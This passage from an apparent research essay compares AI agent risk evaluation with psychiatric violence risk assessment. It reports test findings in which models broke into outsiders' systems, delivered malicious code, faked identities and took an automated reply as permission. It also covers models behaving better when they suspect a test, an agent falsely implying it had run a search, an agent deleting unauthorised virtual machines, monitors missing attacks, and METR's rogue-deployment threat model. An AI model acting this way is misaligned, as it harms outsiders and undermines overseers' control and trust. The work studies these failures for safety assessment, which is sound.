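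The two zeros at the bottom have different causes. Opus 5.5 never developed an attack. GPT-5.5 sometimes did, but mostly gave up because it expected to fail or had already failed, for example at opening an account. Its zero partly reflects limited capability, and a more skilled model with the same propensity would have a worse score. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low because the model reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs hit the limit on how much text it can hold before finishing the test.

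Small changes in the instructions had large effects. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early trials and added one sentence to the instructions, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to four of 49. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. An automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, Astra treated that reply as permission, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. The reply is a standard part of the software AISI uses to test agents, and changing it might change the rate.

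### Why the rates are not forecasts

The first table does not mean that Mythos 5.1 will do something severely harmful in a third of its runs. Anthropic's auditor actively tries to draw out bad behaviour, and AISI gave its scenario-writing process guidance on what tends to produce it. Both organisations also switched off the filters that would have blocked much of this behaviour in a released product. Neither knows how often customers put an agent in a comparable position.

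Two reasonable tests can also give very different results for the same model. Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 33% of runs at Anthropic, but attempted to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of runs at AISI. Some of that gap exists because the two organisations counted different things. Anthropic, for example, counted faking an identity as severely harmful. I doubt this explains a hundredfold difference. The rest presumably comes from differences in the scenarios and in how hard the auditor pushed the model.

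Such tests are more useful for comparing models under identical conditions, or one model under two conditions, as with the extra sentence about scope. Even then, the ranking may differ in another test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. But in the first round of AISI's test, Souly and colleagues found that Astra attempted to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs and Sol in 6%.

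Both results can be right, because most coding tasks at a company have a legitimate solution, while AISI's exercises begin after every legitimate route has apparently failed. Astra may be the safer of the two on ordinary tasks but the more dangerous when it is stuck. A bank using it to tidy up old code should give more weight to OpenAI's ranking, while a security firm that leaves it working overnight on hard targets should give more weight to AISI's. OpenAI later added to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

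### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test or simulation. It can make a measured rate too high or too low. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may be careless in ways it wouldn't be with real people, which raises the rate. If it suspects that someone is testing its alignment, it may behave better than usual, which lowers the rate.

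There is evidence for both. In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's hacking exercise, the model reasoned that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. The environment was in fact a simulation, and some of the auditor's messages did read as though a language model had written them. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol and under 10% for the other models.

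The opposite worry applies to the models with the best scores. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while Anthropic's later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the later models are better aligned or only better at spotting the test. The publication Transformer reported a similar concern that Astra might be behaving well to pass OpenAI's alignment tests.

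Reading the chain of thought reveals only the suspicions a model writes down. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned testing alignment. The question itself may have suggested the idea, so the true rate of suspicion during the runs is probably between 2% and 45%.

AISI advises counting bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation, because models also say this when it is false. Mythos 5 did so during real attacks, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for the rate of simulation awareness in the company's internal use, where the work was real. A model can also invent evidence that it is in a simulation. Astra once decided that a string was fake because it had 63 characters instead of 64, but Souly and colleagues counted 64.

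How much difference this makes to a forecast depends on how often the model makes the same mistake in real use. Suppose it does harm only when it believes that its surroundings are simulated, and is equally reckless whenever it believes this. Then:

> rate in real use = rate in the test × (share of real runs with that belief ÷ share of test runs with that belief)

If a model holds the belief in 80% of test runs and 0.76% of real ones, the real rate is about a hundredth of the test rate. Someone defending the model could fairly apply that discount to ordinary office work, but not to the situation that led to the incidents. During its real attack, Mythos 5 described the tool outputs as part of a simulation in 72% of cases, which is close enough to 80% that the discount almost disappears. So I think AISI is right about whether such behaviour reveals a problem, but the advice doesn't help much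 with estimating how often the problem will occur.

### Forecasts that someone checked

OpenAI's deployment simulation is the nearest thing AI has to the follow-up studies of released patients. Before releasing a new model, researchers take users' real conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counts the misbehaviour in these replies. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations to see how far off their estimate was.

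Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this on four releases using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although those forecasts used a method they had changed after the model's release.

Simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 84% of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For the kinds of misbehaviour where the two methods could be compared, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

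Simulation did less well against the simpler method of predicting that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. Psychiatrists similarly find it hard to improve on a person's past violence as a predictor of future violence. For GPT-5.4, the two methods were about equally accurate on average, and simulation was more accurate on only 11 of 20 categories. But it was more accurate on eight of the 11 categories whose rates had changed substantially, where accuracy mattered more.

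The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between their test environment and the one real users had. They suspect the main cause was a mismatch, since corrected, between the software pipeline they used to generate replies and the live product's. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the environments had matched perfectly. An assessor who re-creates an incident with an invented internet should expect errors at least as large as theirs.

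Because the prompts come from real users, the method also largely avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. When the researchers asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. For simulated deployments, this and two other measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real conversations.

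Later uses of the method have been harder to check. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had changed its simulation so much since the previous release that it could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened. If developers keep improving the method between releases, its forecasts may never be checked.

The same document contains one encouraging check on agents. A simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work predicted that Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and monitoring of the real work found an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking. Some of the simulated tasks began from transcripts of an earlier version of Sol at work, which gave the forecast an advantage it wouldn't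 have with an entirely new model.

These studies mostly count behavior that is minor compared with breaking into a company. Sample size limits what they can show about serious harm. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

### Rare failures and many copies

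If none of *n* runs goes wrong, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, the same limit already applied to METR's scan. If each run goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for small *p* is close to *e*^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, or when *p* is about 3/*n*.

Opus 5.5 made no attempts to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, so the upper limit on its rate is 1%. GPT-5.5 made none in 500, so its upper limit is 0.6%. Mythos 5.1 made one attempt in 300 runs, but it would take many more runs to tell whether its rate really differs from that of Opus 5.5.

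Even these limits are optimistic. The 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and if attempts at the same scenario tend to turn out alike, they tell us less than 300 separate scenarios would. In the worst case, they are equivalent to only 100 runs, and the limit for Opus 5.5 rises to 3%. That limit also applies only to scenarios like the ones AISI wrote. Showing through repeated runs alone that a failure happens less than once in a million runs would take 3 million runs without a failure, which would be very expensive at 200 turns each.

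It is usually more practical to estimate separately how often the dangerous condition arises and how often harm follows, and then to multiply by the number of runs:

> expected harms = rate of the triggering condition × rate of harm given the condition × number of runs

In an example with invented numbers, customers start an agent 10 million times a day. One run in 100,000 leaves the agent with an impossible task and a way onto the internet, and it breaks into something in 3% of those runs. On average, this situation arises 100 times a day and leads to three break-ins. The chance of a day with none is *e*^(−3), or about 5%.

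The rate is three in 10 million runs. A tester who tried 10,000 ordinary runs before the release would have had a 99.7% chance of seeing no incidents. A customer who uses the agent ten times a day could go for centuries without one. Across all customers, however, there would be a break-in nearly every day, so the developer could not justify calling the behaviour acceptable just because it is extremely rare.

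The forecast changes in proportion to the middle term, and the two tests' estimates of that term differ about a hundredfold. If the agent did harm in 33% of triggering runs, the rate for Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's test, there would be 33 harmful runs a day. At AISI's rate of 0.3%, there would be about two a week. Neither test reproduces the condition exactly, and safeguards would stop some of the attempts.

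An average can also mislead, because copies of the same AI system don't act independently. If a service that thousands of agents rely on breaks down, thousands of tasks become impossible in the same hour, and the agents facing them all have the same weights and tendencies. An average of three break-ins a day might mean several weeks with none and then dozens in one afternoon.

### How long a verdict lasts

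A finding about one model is poor evidence about its successor. In AISI's test, the rate rose from 0% to 7% to 32% over three generations of OpenAI's models, and fell from 60% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1.

A verdict can also become outdated even if the model's name stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more over the life of one model than it changed when the next model arrived. They can't fully separate the causes, but OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions during that time, and customers may have changed their requests. The largest shifts, however, came with new models.

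Safeguards don't reliably carry over from one model to another either. Anthropic ran its incident transcripts through the classifier that blocks risky actions in its coding product. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's, whose attack looked more like a normal exercise. An assessor who had cleared a system because of that classifier would need to reassess it if the developer changed the model, even if the new model were no more likely to attempt harm.

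For these reasons, a verdict should name the version of the model, its tools, its standing instructions and its safeguards, and should lapse when any of them changes in a way that could affect the behaviour. Repeating the full investigation after each small update would be impractical, but rerunning a fixed set of replications takes less work, and a change in the results would be a good reason to investigate further.

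Developers who retrain a model after an incident have to show more than a better score on the scenario from that incident. Scores can improve because the model has learned that scenario, because it now recognises the test, or because it would have improved anyway. Anthropic's experiment with extra training exercises controlled for the last of these. Midway through training, Mythos 5 averaged about 5.2 for biased reasoning. That average fell to 2.8 with the exercises and to 4.1 in the released model, which finished training without them. Nearly half of the improvement would therefore have happened without the exercises.

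The other two explanations need different evidence. Fresh scenarios, which the developer has neither trained on nor used to choose between versions, would help to rule out the possibility that the model has learned only to pass the test. This will matter more now that Anthropic has made its three replications a standard part of testing before release. Anthropic's earlier tests show how much a fixed set of tests can miss. They found only a small difference between the two candidate versions of Mythos 5, within the usual variation between training runs, because none of them combined an impossible task with mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real.

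It is harder to rule out the possibility that the new version merely recognises tests. Assessors can compare the old and new versions in simulated deployments, where both seldom suspect they are being tested. They can also compare how many attempts filters block in real use, provided that the filters stay the same and the new version faces similar work. The counts must be large enough to rule out chance. If a filter blocked three break-in attempts in the month before retraining and one in the month after, with the same number of runs in each, a result at least that favourable would occur about 31% of the time even if the retraining had no effect.

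## Should the verdict come from expert judgment, a formula or a structured mix?

Even after a thorough investigation and replications, the evidence can conflict. Mythos 5, for example, often attacked outsiders in one test and kept to its limits in another. Someone has to turn such results into a judgment about risk. Psychiatrists can judge the risk a person poses by weighing the evidence however they think best, by entering it into a formula, or by rating a fixed list of factors and then making up their own minds. Researchers have been comparing experts with formulas since the 1950s.

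### Unaided judgment

A psychiatrist who works without a risk assessment instrument takes the patient's history, examines the patient's mental state, and reads medical and police records. The *Resource Document on Psychiatric Violence Risk Assessment* describes two ways clinicians then use this information. They look for factors that research has linked to violence, such as drug use or an early first arrest, and they reason about causes. For example, if a man has delusions that his wife is persecuting him, a psychiatrist can conclude that living with her raises the risk of violence, even though there is usually no study showing by how much.

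This approach is quick, flexible and focused on the particular patient. But as *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* points out, its structure varies between clinicians, and perhaps from patient to patient. When a prediction is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the clinician missed a fact or gave it too little weight.

Courts have continued to accept such testimony long after *Barefoot*. In *Coble v. Texas* (2011), a psychiatrist testified from unaided judgment that a defendant he had not seen in 18 years was at high risk of reoffending. The American Psychological Association told the US Supreme Court it should not rely on this method. The Court declined to hear the case, and the death sentence stood.

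### A formula

The VRAG is an actuarial instrument, meaning that it relies on a fixed formula. The table shows the lowest and highest scores for each of its twelve items, taken from a scoring form in the State of Tennessee's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG)*.

| Item | Lowest score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lived with both parents to age 16 | Yes: −2 | No: +3 |
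| Trouble at elementary school | None: −1 | Severe: +5 |
| Signs of alcohol problems, including a parent's | None: −1 | Four or five: +2 |
| Marital status | Has been married: −2 | Never married: +1 |
| Earlier non-violent offences, weighted by type | Total of 0: −2 | Total of 3 or more: +3 |
| Failure on an earlier conditional release | No: 0 | Yes: +3 |
| Age at the offence | 39 or over: −5 | 26 or under: +2 |
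| Injury to the victim | Death: −2 | Slight or none: +2 |
| Female victim | Yes: −1 | No: +1 |
| Personality disorder | No: −2 | Yes: +3 |
| Schizophrenia | Yes: −3 | No: +1 |
| Psychopathy Checklist, a rating of traits such as callousness | 9 or under: −3 | 35 or over: +12 |

An imaginary man of 24 broke another man's nose in a fight. The victim was male (+1) and came home from hospital the same day (+1). The attacker's parents separated when he was ten (+3), he had moderate trouble at school (+2), and he has never married (+1). He drank too much as a teenager, which by itself scores 0. He has no earlier offences (−2) and no failed release (0). His age scores +2. He has no personality disorder (−2) and no schizophrenia (+1), and he scores 12 on the Psychopathy Checklist (−1). His total is 6, which is medium on the Tennessee form.

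If the victim had died, the total would have been 3. Killing someone lowers the score, odd as that seems, because the points reflect correlations in the group on which the developers built the tool, whether or not anyone can explain them. People who commit the most serious crimes are generally less likely to repeat them, although long prison sentences make this hard to measure.

The developers then checked how many people in each range of scores were violent again. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) reproduces the results for 618 violent offenders in nine categories. None of the 11 people in the lowest category was violent again, compared with 41 of 116 (35%) in the fifth and all nine in the highest.

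Two assessors who apply a formula to the same facts should reach almost the same score, and anyone can check their addition. But the formula leaves out anything not on its list. A man who has just broken his leg is less likely to attack anyone, but his score stays the same. The formula also gives little help with treatment, because it scores things nobody can change, such as where the man grew up. It may not work for people unlike those it was built on. Assessors using the Tennessee form are told not to give women a risk category, because research has not shown that the VRAG predicts violence by women.

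### A structured mix

Psychologists call the mixed method structured professional judgment, and the HCR-20 is its most widely used tool for adults. *Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* (Douglas, Hart and colleagues, 2013) lists the tool's 20 factors on three scales.

| Scale | Problems with |
| --- | --- |
| Historical (the past) | Violence; other antisocial behaviour; relationships; employment; substance use; major mental disorder; personality disorder; traumatic experiences; violent attitudes; response to treatment or supervision |
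| Clinical (recent) | Insight; violent thoughts or intent; symptoms of major mental disorder; instability; response to treatment or supervision |
| Risk management (the future) | Professional services and plans; living situation; personal support; response to treatment or supervision; stress or coping |

The assessor works through seven steps:

1. Gather the facts from interviews and records.
2. Rate each factor as absent, possibly or partly present, or present.
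3. Rate how relevant each factor is to managing this person's risk, as low, moderate or high.
4. Write a formulation, a short causal account of why this person has been violent and what would make it happen again.
5. Describe scenarios of future violence.
6. Plan how to prevent them, through treatment, supervision or security.
7. Rate the overall risk, the risk of serious physical harm and the risk of imminent violence, each as low, moderate or high.

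For the man who broke someone's nose, the formulation might be that he hits people when he is drunk and thinks they are laughing at him. Unlike a VRAG score of 6, that suggests a scenario (a crowded bar on a Friday) and a plan (treatment for drinking).

Under the HCR-20, no fixed number of factors makes someone high risk. The assessor may decide that one factor outweighs the other 19, and can add factors that are not on the list. The HCR-20 makes no long-term prediction. Its developers recommend a new assessment every 6 to 12 months, or sooner if something important changes.

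### What the comparisons found

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared clinicians with formulas. The formulas were about as accurate as the clinicians, or more accurate, in all but one study, as Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) recount in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*. In 2000 Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and much more accurate in roughly a third of the comparisons, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*. A 2006 review of 67 studies found that formulas were 13% more accurate overall and 17% more accurate for violent or criminal behaviour.

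These reviews covered many kinds of judgment, including career assessments, so they are only partly about violence. Viljoen and colleagues looked for reviews of research on offending and found nine. Those nine favoured structured methods, but their evidence was poor. The 46 usable studies covered 11,174 people, and 89% of the studies had a high risk of bias. Only 12 studies tested unaided judgment and a risk assessment tool on the same people. In 41% of the studies, the researchers inferred the expert's opinion from a legal decision, such as whether someone was released.

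The comparisons were also unfair because professionals made most of the unaided judgments during their ordinary work, while researchers produced all the structured ratings, presumably with more time and care.

*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2024), by Viljoen and Goossens, provides better evidence. It pooled 31 studies that compared the two methods directly, with 45,673 judgments in all. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better, even after the researchers allowed for the risk of bias. This mostly settles whether structure helps, though the advantage may be modest.

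Some of the experts' disadvantage may come from not learning how their predictions turned out. In a 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid, untrained people recruited online predicted reoffending about as accurately as a commercial tool, but each person made 50 predictions and was told after every one whether it was right. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 without this feedback, prediction tools did significantly better than the people.

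Formulas and structured judgment differ much less in accuracy. In 2010 Yang, Wong and Coid compared nine tools of both kinds and found them moderately accurate. A 2011 review of 68 studies, with 25,980 participants, found that the two kinds did about equally well, as did Guy's 2008 review of 113 studies of structured judgment. One review of sexual offending did favour formulas, but few of its studies tested both methods on the same people.

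Results from a tool's developers deserve less weight than independent results. Palo Alto University describes a 2013 analysis in which tool designers reported accuracy about twice as high as independent researchers did. None of the designers' 25 studies disclosed the conflict of interest.

### Which parts of the structured method have evidence

An expert's final judgment seems to add to a good list of factors. *Violence Risk Assessment with the HCR-20V3 in Legal Contexts* (2022) reports that the final rating improved on the item scores alone in 15 of 17 studies of the previous version of the HCR-20.

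Raters also agree fairly well. The same review reports 17 evaluations of agreement on Version 3, covering 465 people. Most scores were between 0.70 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Many HCR-20 studies took place under research conditions, though, and agreement may be lower among busy clinicians.

The steps that make the HCR-20 most useful after an incident have the least evidence behind them. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* reviewed 206 papers and found that 92% of the studies of Version 2 simply added up the item scores, which turns the tool into a formula and ignores the judgment it is meant to guide. None of the 21 studies of Version 3 examined scenario planning or the management plan. The quality of the formulation depends heavily on who writes it, and Hopton, Cree and colleagues (2018), in *An Evaluation of the Quality of HCR-20 Risk Formulations*,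 cite evidence that not all clinicians can write a good one.

Predictive studies also can't show that a factor causes violence. If people with few friends are violent more often, finding them friends wouldn't necessarily prevent an assault. Resampling lets AI developers test causes more directly.

### Bias from arrest records

Instruments can carry over racial bias from the records they rely on. Assessors using the VRAG form must count all arrests, including juvenile ones, and treat any new arrest during a conditional release as a failure. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, those people will get higher scores.

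*On the Ethics and Practicalities of Artificial Intelligence, Risk Assessment, and Race* (Hogan, Davidge and Corabian, 2021) describes an analysis of many studies of police decisions. Officers were more likely to arrest members of minority groups even after the researchers allowed for the seriousness of the offence, the strength of the evidence, the presence of witnesses and the suspect's record.

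More reassuringly, Skeem and Lowenkamp found that people with the same score on one tool were later arrested at about the same rate whatever their race, although average scores differed between racial groups. That difference could be justified if one group really does commit more violence.

But this check can't detect a bias that also affects the recorded outcome. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups will commit a violent act, and police arrest half of the violent people in one group and a third of those in the other. The arrest rates will be 15% and 10%. A formula that rates the first group as 50% more dangerous will look perfectly accurate, although the two groups are equally violent.

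Structured judgment reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An HCR-20 assessor can count violence that never led to an arrest and ignore an arrest that looks unjustified. But the assessor may also be prejudiced, and researchers have not tested the tool enough on ethnic minorities.

A formula that scored AI systems by counting known incidents would have a similar fault, because it would penalise developers for searching thoroughly. Assessors could avoid much of this by scoring all models on the same tests under the same conditions.

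### Does a group's rate apply to one person?

In 2007 the psychologists Hart, Michie and Cooke attacked formulas on mathematical grounds. They argued that the VRAG's estimates were so imprecise for any one person that they were "virtually meaningless". Their calculation used a standard formula for a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true rate in 95% of samples:

> (*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

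Here *r* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of people, and *z* is 1.96. In the VRAG's fifth category, *r* is 0.35 and *n* is 116, which gives a range of 27% to 44% for the group. Hart and colleagues set *n* to 1 to get the uncertainty about one member, and the range widened to between 3% and 91%.

The statisticians Imrey and Dawid replied that this misuses the formula. A sample of one person with a rate of 35% would require 35% of a person to reoffend. Whatever the value of *n*, the formula estimates the rate in the group the sample came from, and a smaller sample only makes that estimate worse.

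They also showed that no other formula could do this with such data. Suppose everyone in one large group has a 60% chance of being violent again, while in another group 60% of the people are certain to be violent again and the rest never will be. If you pick two people at random from either group, the chance that both will be violent again is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The chance that exactly one will be is 48%, and the chance that neither will be is 16%. Because these figures are the same for both groups, one outcome per person isn't enough to tell whether people's own risks differ. You would need to observe the same people repeatedly.

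The original worry is still partly right, because the 35% is an average over people whose own risks may vary widely, and nobody can tell from the data how widely. An expert witness should say that about a third of offenders with similar scores were violent again, without implying that the tool has measured this man's own risk. Unaided experts can't measure it either. A formula can still be useful to a hospital that doesn't know each person's risk. Supervising people in the top categories more closely will probably prevent more violence than giving the same supervision to people chosen at random.

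With AI, assessors can make the repeated observations that Imrey and Dawid require. AISI, for example, ran Mythos 5 five times through each of its 100 scenarios, and the model attempted an attack in 60% of runs. If its chance of attacking were 60% in every scenario, all five runs would match in only about nine of the 100 scenarios (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ is about 0.09). If it always attacked in 60 scenarios and never in the other 40, all five runs would match in every scenario. AISI's results can therefore help show whether the risk depends on the scenario, and assessors could never learn this kind of thing about people from the VRAG data.

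An assessor can measure one model's risk in a re-created situation by rerunning it, but more reruns won't show how closely that situation resembles real use.

### Why AI has no VRAG

Building a formula takes many cases with known outcomes. The VRAG's developers used data on 618 offenders, 192 of whom were violent again. Imrey and Dawid describe a later study by Hart and Cooke that fitted a four-part formula to 90 offenders, only 16 of whom had reoffended. With so few cases, the estimates were very imprecise. Anthropic's searches found only four serious incidents, and adding every incident that other developers have disclosed would still leave far too few to build a formula.

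A formula fitted to past cases also needs to be tested on new ones, which is called external validation. *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice* (Fazel and Wolf, 2018) lists ten questions to ask about an instrument, and many of them concern this kind of testing. No instrument for judging whole AI systems seems to have passed such a test. Anthropic says that building alignment tests that represent how a system behaves in real use is an open research problem.

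Moving a formula to a new group can also make its risk estimates wrong even when it still ranks people well, an error that is easy to miss. Wirove, Olver and Haag (2022), in *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised*, applied a newer version of the VRAG to people in Alberta whom courts had found not criminally responsible because of mental disorder. It ranked them well (good discrimination) but substantially overestimated how many would be violent (poor calibration). A formula built on one developer's models could likewise rank another developer's models correctly but give risk estimates that are several times too high or too low.

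Formulas are more realistic for individual runs, which are far more numerous. A monitor that scores each action is already close to an actuarial instrument. But developers have to be careful about how such a monitor learns. Hogan and colleagues imagine an algorithm that warns police about a man, whom officers then detain before he hurts anyone. Because he was never violent, the algorithm counts its warning as a mistake and gives less weight to the same signs in future. It therefore gets worse as the police get better at preventing violence. A monitor that blocks break-ins would have the same problem if its developer counted only completed break-ins as correct warnings.

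Assessors therefore need structured judgment to reach a verdict on a whole system, with measured rates as part of the evidence. The main alternative at present is unaided judgment, and the studies of violence give good reason to avoid it.

### Two partial structures

Anthropic's assessment of its security incidents includes a simple table that rates three transcripts on three behaviours each, with colours running from green to red. Mythos 5 gets red for ignoring strong evidence that its surroundings were real, red for disregarding whether this mattered, and orange for weak signs that its statements didn't reflect its internal state. The research model gets yellow, green and orange, and Opus 4.7 gets green, yellow and yellow.

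Anthropic calls this a "subjective assessment". The table makes its reasoning easy to follow and correctly draws attention to Mythos 5, but some of the colours are questionable. Opus 4.7 gets green for accepting that its target was real, although it then attacked a company it knew was real. The research model gets green for showing some concern about real-world effects, yet in reruns it usually didn't stop as soon as it recognised a real victim. The table also doesn't rate every model on the same things. The third rating covers internal state for two models, but for Opus 4.7 it covers whether the model checked its authorisation.

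A table of this kind describes what happened in a transcript. To judge future risk, an assessor would also have to consider where the system will run and what could stop it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers more of this. With the help of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR studied the AI agents that these companies were using internally. It asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence under three headings:

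- Means: what harmful actions the agents could take.
- Motive: whether they might attempt such actions.
- Opportunity: whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It expected that to change within months.

This structure prevents some common mistakes. An assessor who has shown only that a model can break into a server has established means, but still has to consider the other two elements. The structure also helps in choosing safeguards, because removing any one of the three should prevent the harm. In the Mythos 5 incident, opportunity would have been the easiest to remove, by disconnecting the test from the internet.

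"Motive" is a misleading word for that incident, though. Mythos 5 showed no wish to harm anyone, and an assessor looking for one might have cleared it. METR's own definition, whether the agents might attempt harmful actions, is better because it includes recklessness. METR also acknowledges that the process has "no established template". The three headings list what an assessor should cover, but not which facts matter most under each or how to combine them.

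### An illustration: Mythos 5 and the HCR-20

The example below applies the seven steps of the HCR-20 to Mythos 5. It is only an illustration, because nobody has tested the HCR-20 on AI systems and the ratings are one possible reading of the evidence.

Suppose a company wants to leave Mythos 5 working overnight on its software projects for the next 90 days, with internet access and Anthropic's usual safeguards. The company asks how likely Mythos 5 is to break into an outsider's computer.

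For the first step, the assessor has the incident transcript, the reruns, the replications and AISI's tests. The main unknown is how often the company's own tasks will leave the model stuck.

The table covers the next two steps. It adapts 13 of the 20 factors, combining some of them. The other seven, such as employment and traumatic experiences, have no sensible equivalent, and inventing equivalents would only make the assessment look more thorough than it is. "Experiment" means someone changed the factor, or something close to it, and measured the effect. "Observation" means the factor has appeared, but nobody has shown how much it adds to the risk.

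| Factor | HCR-20 counterpart | Present? | Relevance | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier harmful acts | Violence | Yes | High | Observation, in two organisations' tests |
| Breaking limits in ordinary work | Other antisocial behaviour | Yes | High | Observation, in 59% of simulated runs |
| Explaining away signs that victims are real | Violent attitudes; insight | Yes | Moderate | Experiment, with mixed results |
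| A wish to cause harm | Violent thoughts or intent | No sign | Low | Observation |
| Less careful as a run goes on | Instability | Yes | High | Experiment |
| Ignoring limits | Response to treatment or supervision (on all three scales) | Partly | High | Experiment |
| Gaps in filters and monitoring | Professional services and plans | Partly | High | Experiment, replaying the incident |
| Internet access and powerful tools | Living situation | Yes | High | Observation |
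| Nobody watching overnight | Personal support | Yes | Moderate | Guess |
| Tasks with no legitimate solution | Stress or coping | Unknown | High | Experiment on a related model; a guess about how often they arise |

Judging a factor's presence separately from its relevance changes how we assess Mythos 5's excuses. The model clearly explained away evidence that its victims were real, but stronger evidence changed what it said much more than what it did. The excuses may therefore have been more a symptom than a cause, and training them away might not prevent an attack. They still matter because they can mislead monitors.

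Even the factors tested in experiments have weaker support than those on the original HCR-20, because researchers have followed people after release to see which factors are associated with later violence. Nobody has done the equivalent for AI systems, so the experiments show only what affects behaviour in simulations. Plausible lists can be badly wrong. *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement* describes a study of 37 factors that staff at dog-rehoming centres thought important, of which only four had evidence linking them to human safety.

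The fourth step is the formulation. For Mythos 5 it might be:

> When Mythos 5 can't finish a task by legitimate means, it looks for any route that works, including through other people's systems. It mostly ignores ambiguous signs of harm. Clear, recent limits usually stop it, but their effect fades over a long run. It is most likely to attack again when it is stuck, online and unsupervised for hours.

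The scenarios for the fifth step should include more than a repeat of the incident. In the closest repeat, Mythos 5 can't get a piece of software to work and publishes a malicious package to get round the problem. Less obviously, it might find a supplier's password in the company's files and use it to fetch missing data. In the worst case, it puts malicious code into software that thousands of other companies install. The second scenario seems the most likely because it takes the fewest steps, but that is also a guess.

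The plan in the sixth step follows from the formulation. The company could limit the agent to a list of approved websites, keep passwords out of its reach, repeat the limits throughout each run, and give it a way to report that a task is impossible. It should use a monitor that judges actions without reading the model's reasoning, and one that can block actions as they happen. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviours in its incidents, and that the filters on a related model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The company should still ask for results on attacks that the monitors' designers had not seen.

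In the final step, the rating for "serious physical harm" becomes a rating for serious harm to outsiders. Before the company adopts the plan, reasonable ratings would be moderate for both overall risk and serious harm, and low for an imminent attack. If the filters were off and the system had hard security targets to attack, the overall rating would be high. The company should reassess after 90 days, or sooner if it changes any part of the system.

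Another assessor might rate the overall risk as low, because Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The two assessors have the same evidence about what Mythos 5 does when it is stuck, but the table shows that they probably made different guesses about how often the company's work will leave it stuck. The company could find out by checking a sample of its past runs.

Assessors could also practise by writing down, before each new set of reruns, how often they expect the model to continue, and then comparing their forecasts with the results. Like the people in Dressel and Farid's experiment, they would soon learn whether each prediction was right.

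## When is the risk high enough to restrict or withdraw a system?

The company can't decide from a rating of "moderate" alone whether to leave Mythos 5 working overnight. Two managers could agree that the chance of a break-in over the 90 days is 3% and still disagree about what to do, because one fears the damage to outsiders and the other fears losing months of work. Evidence can in principle settle the probability, but how much risk to accept depends on a value judgment about how bad each kind of mistake would be.

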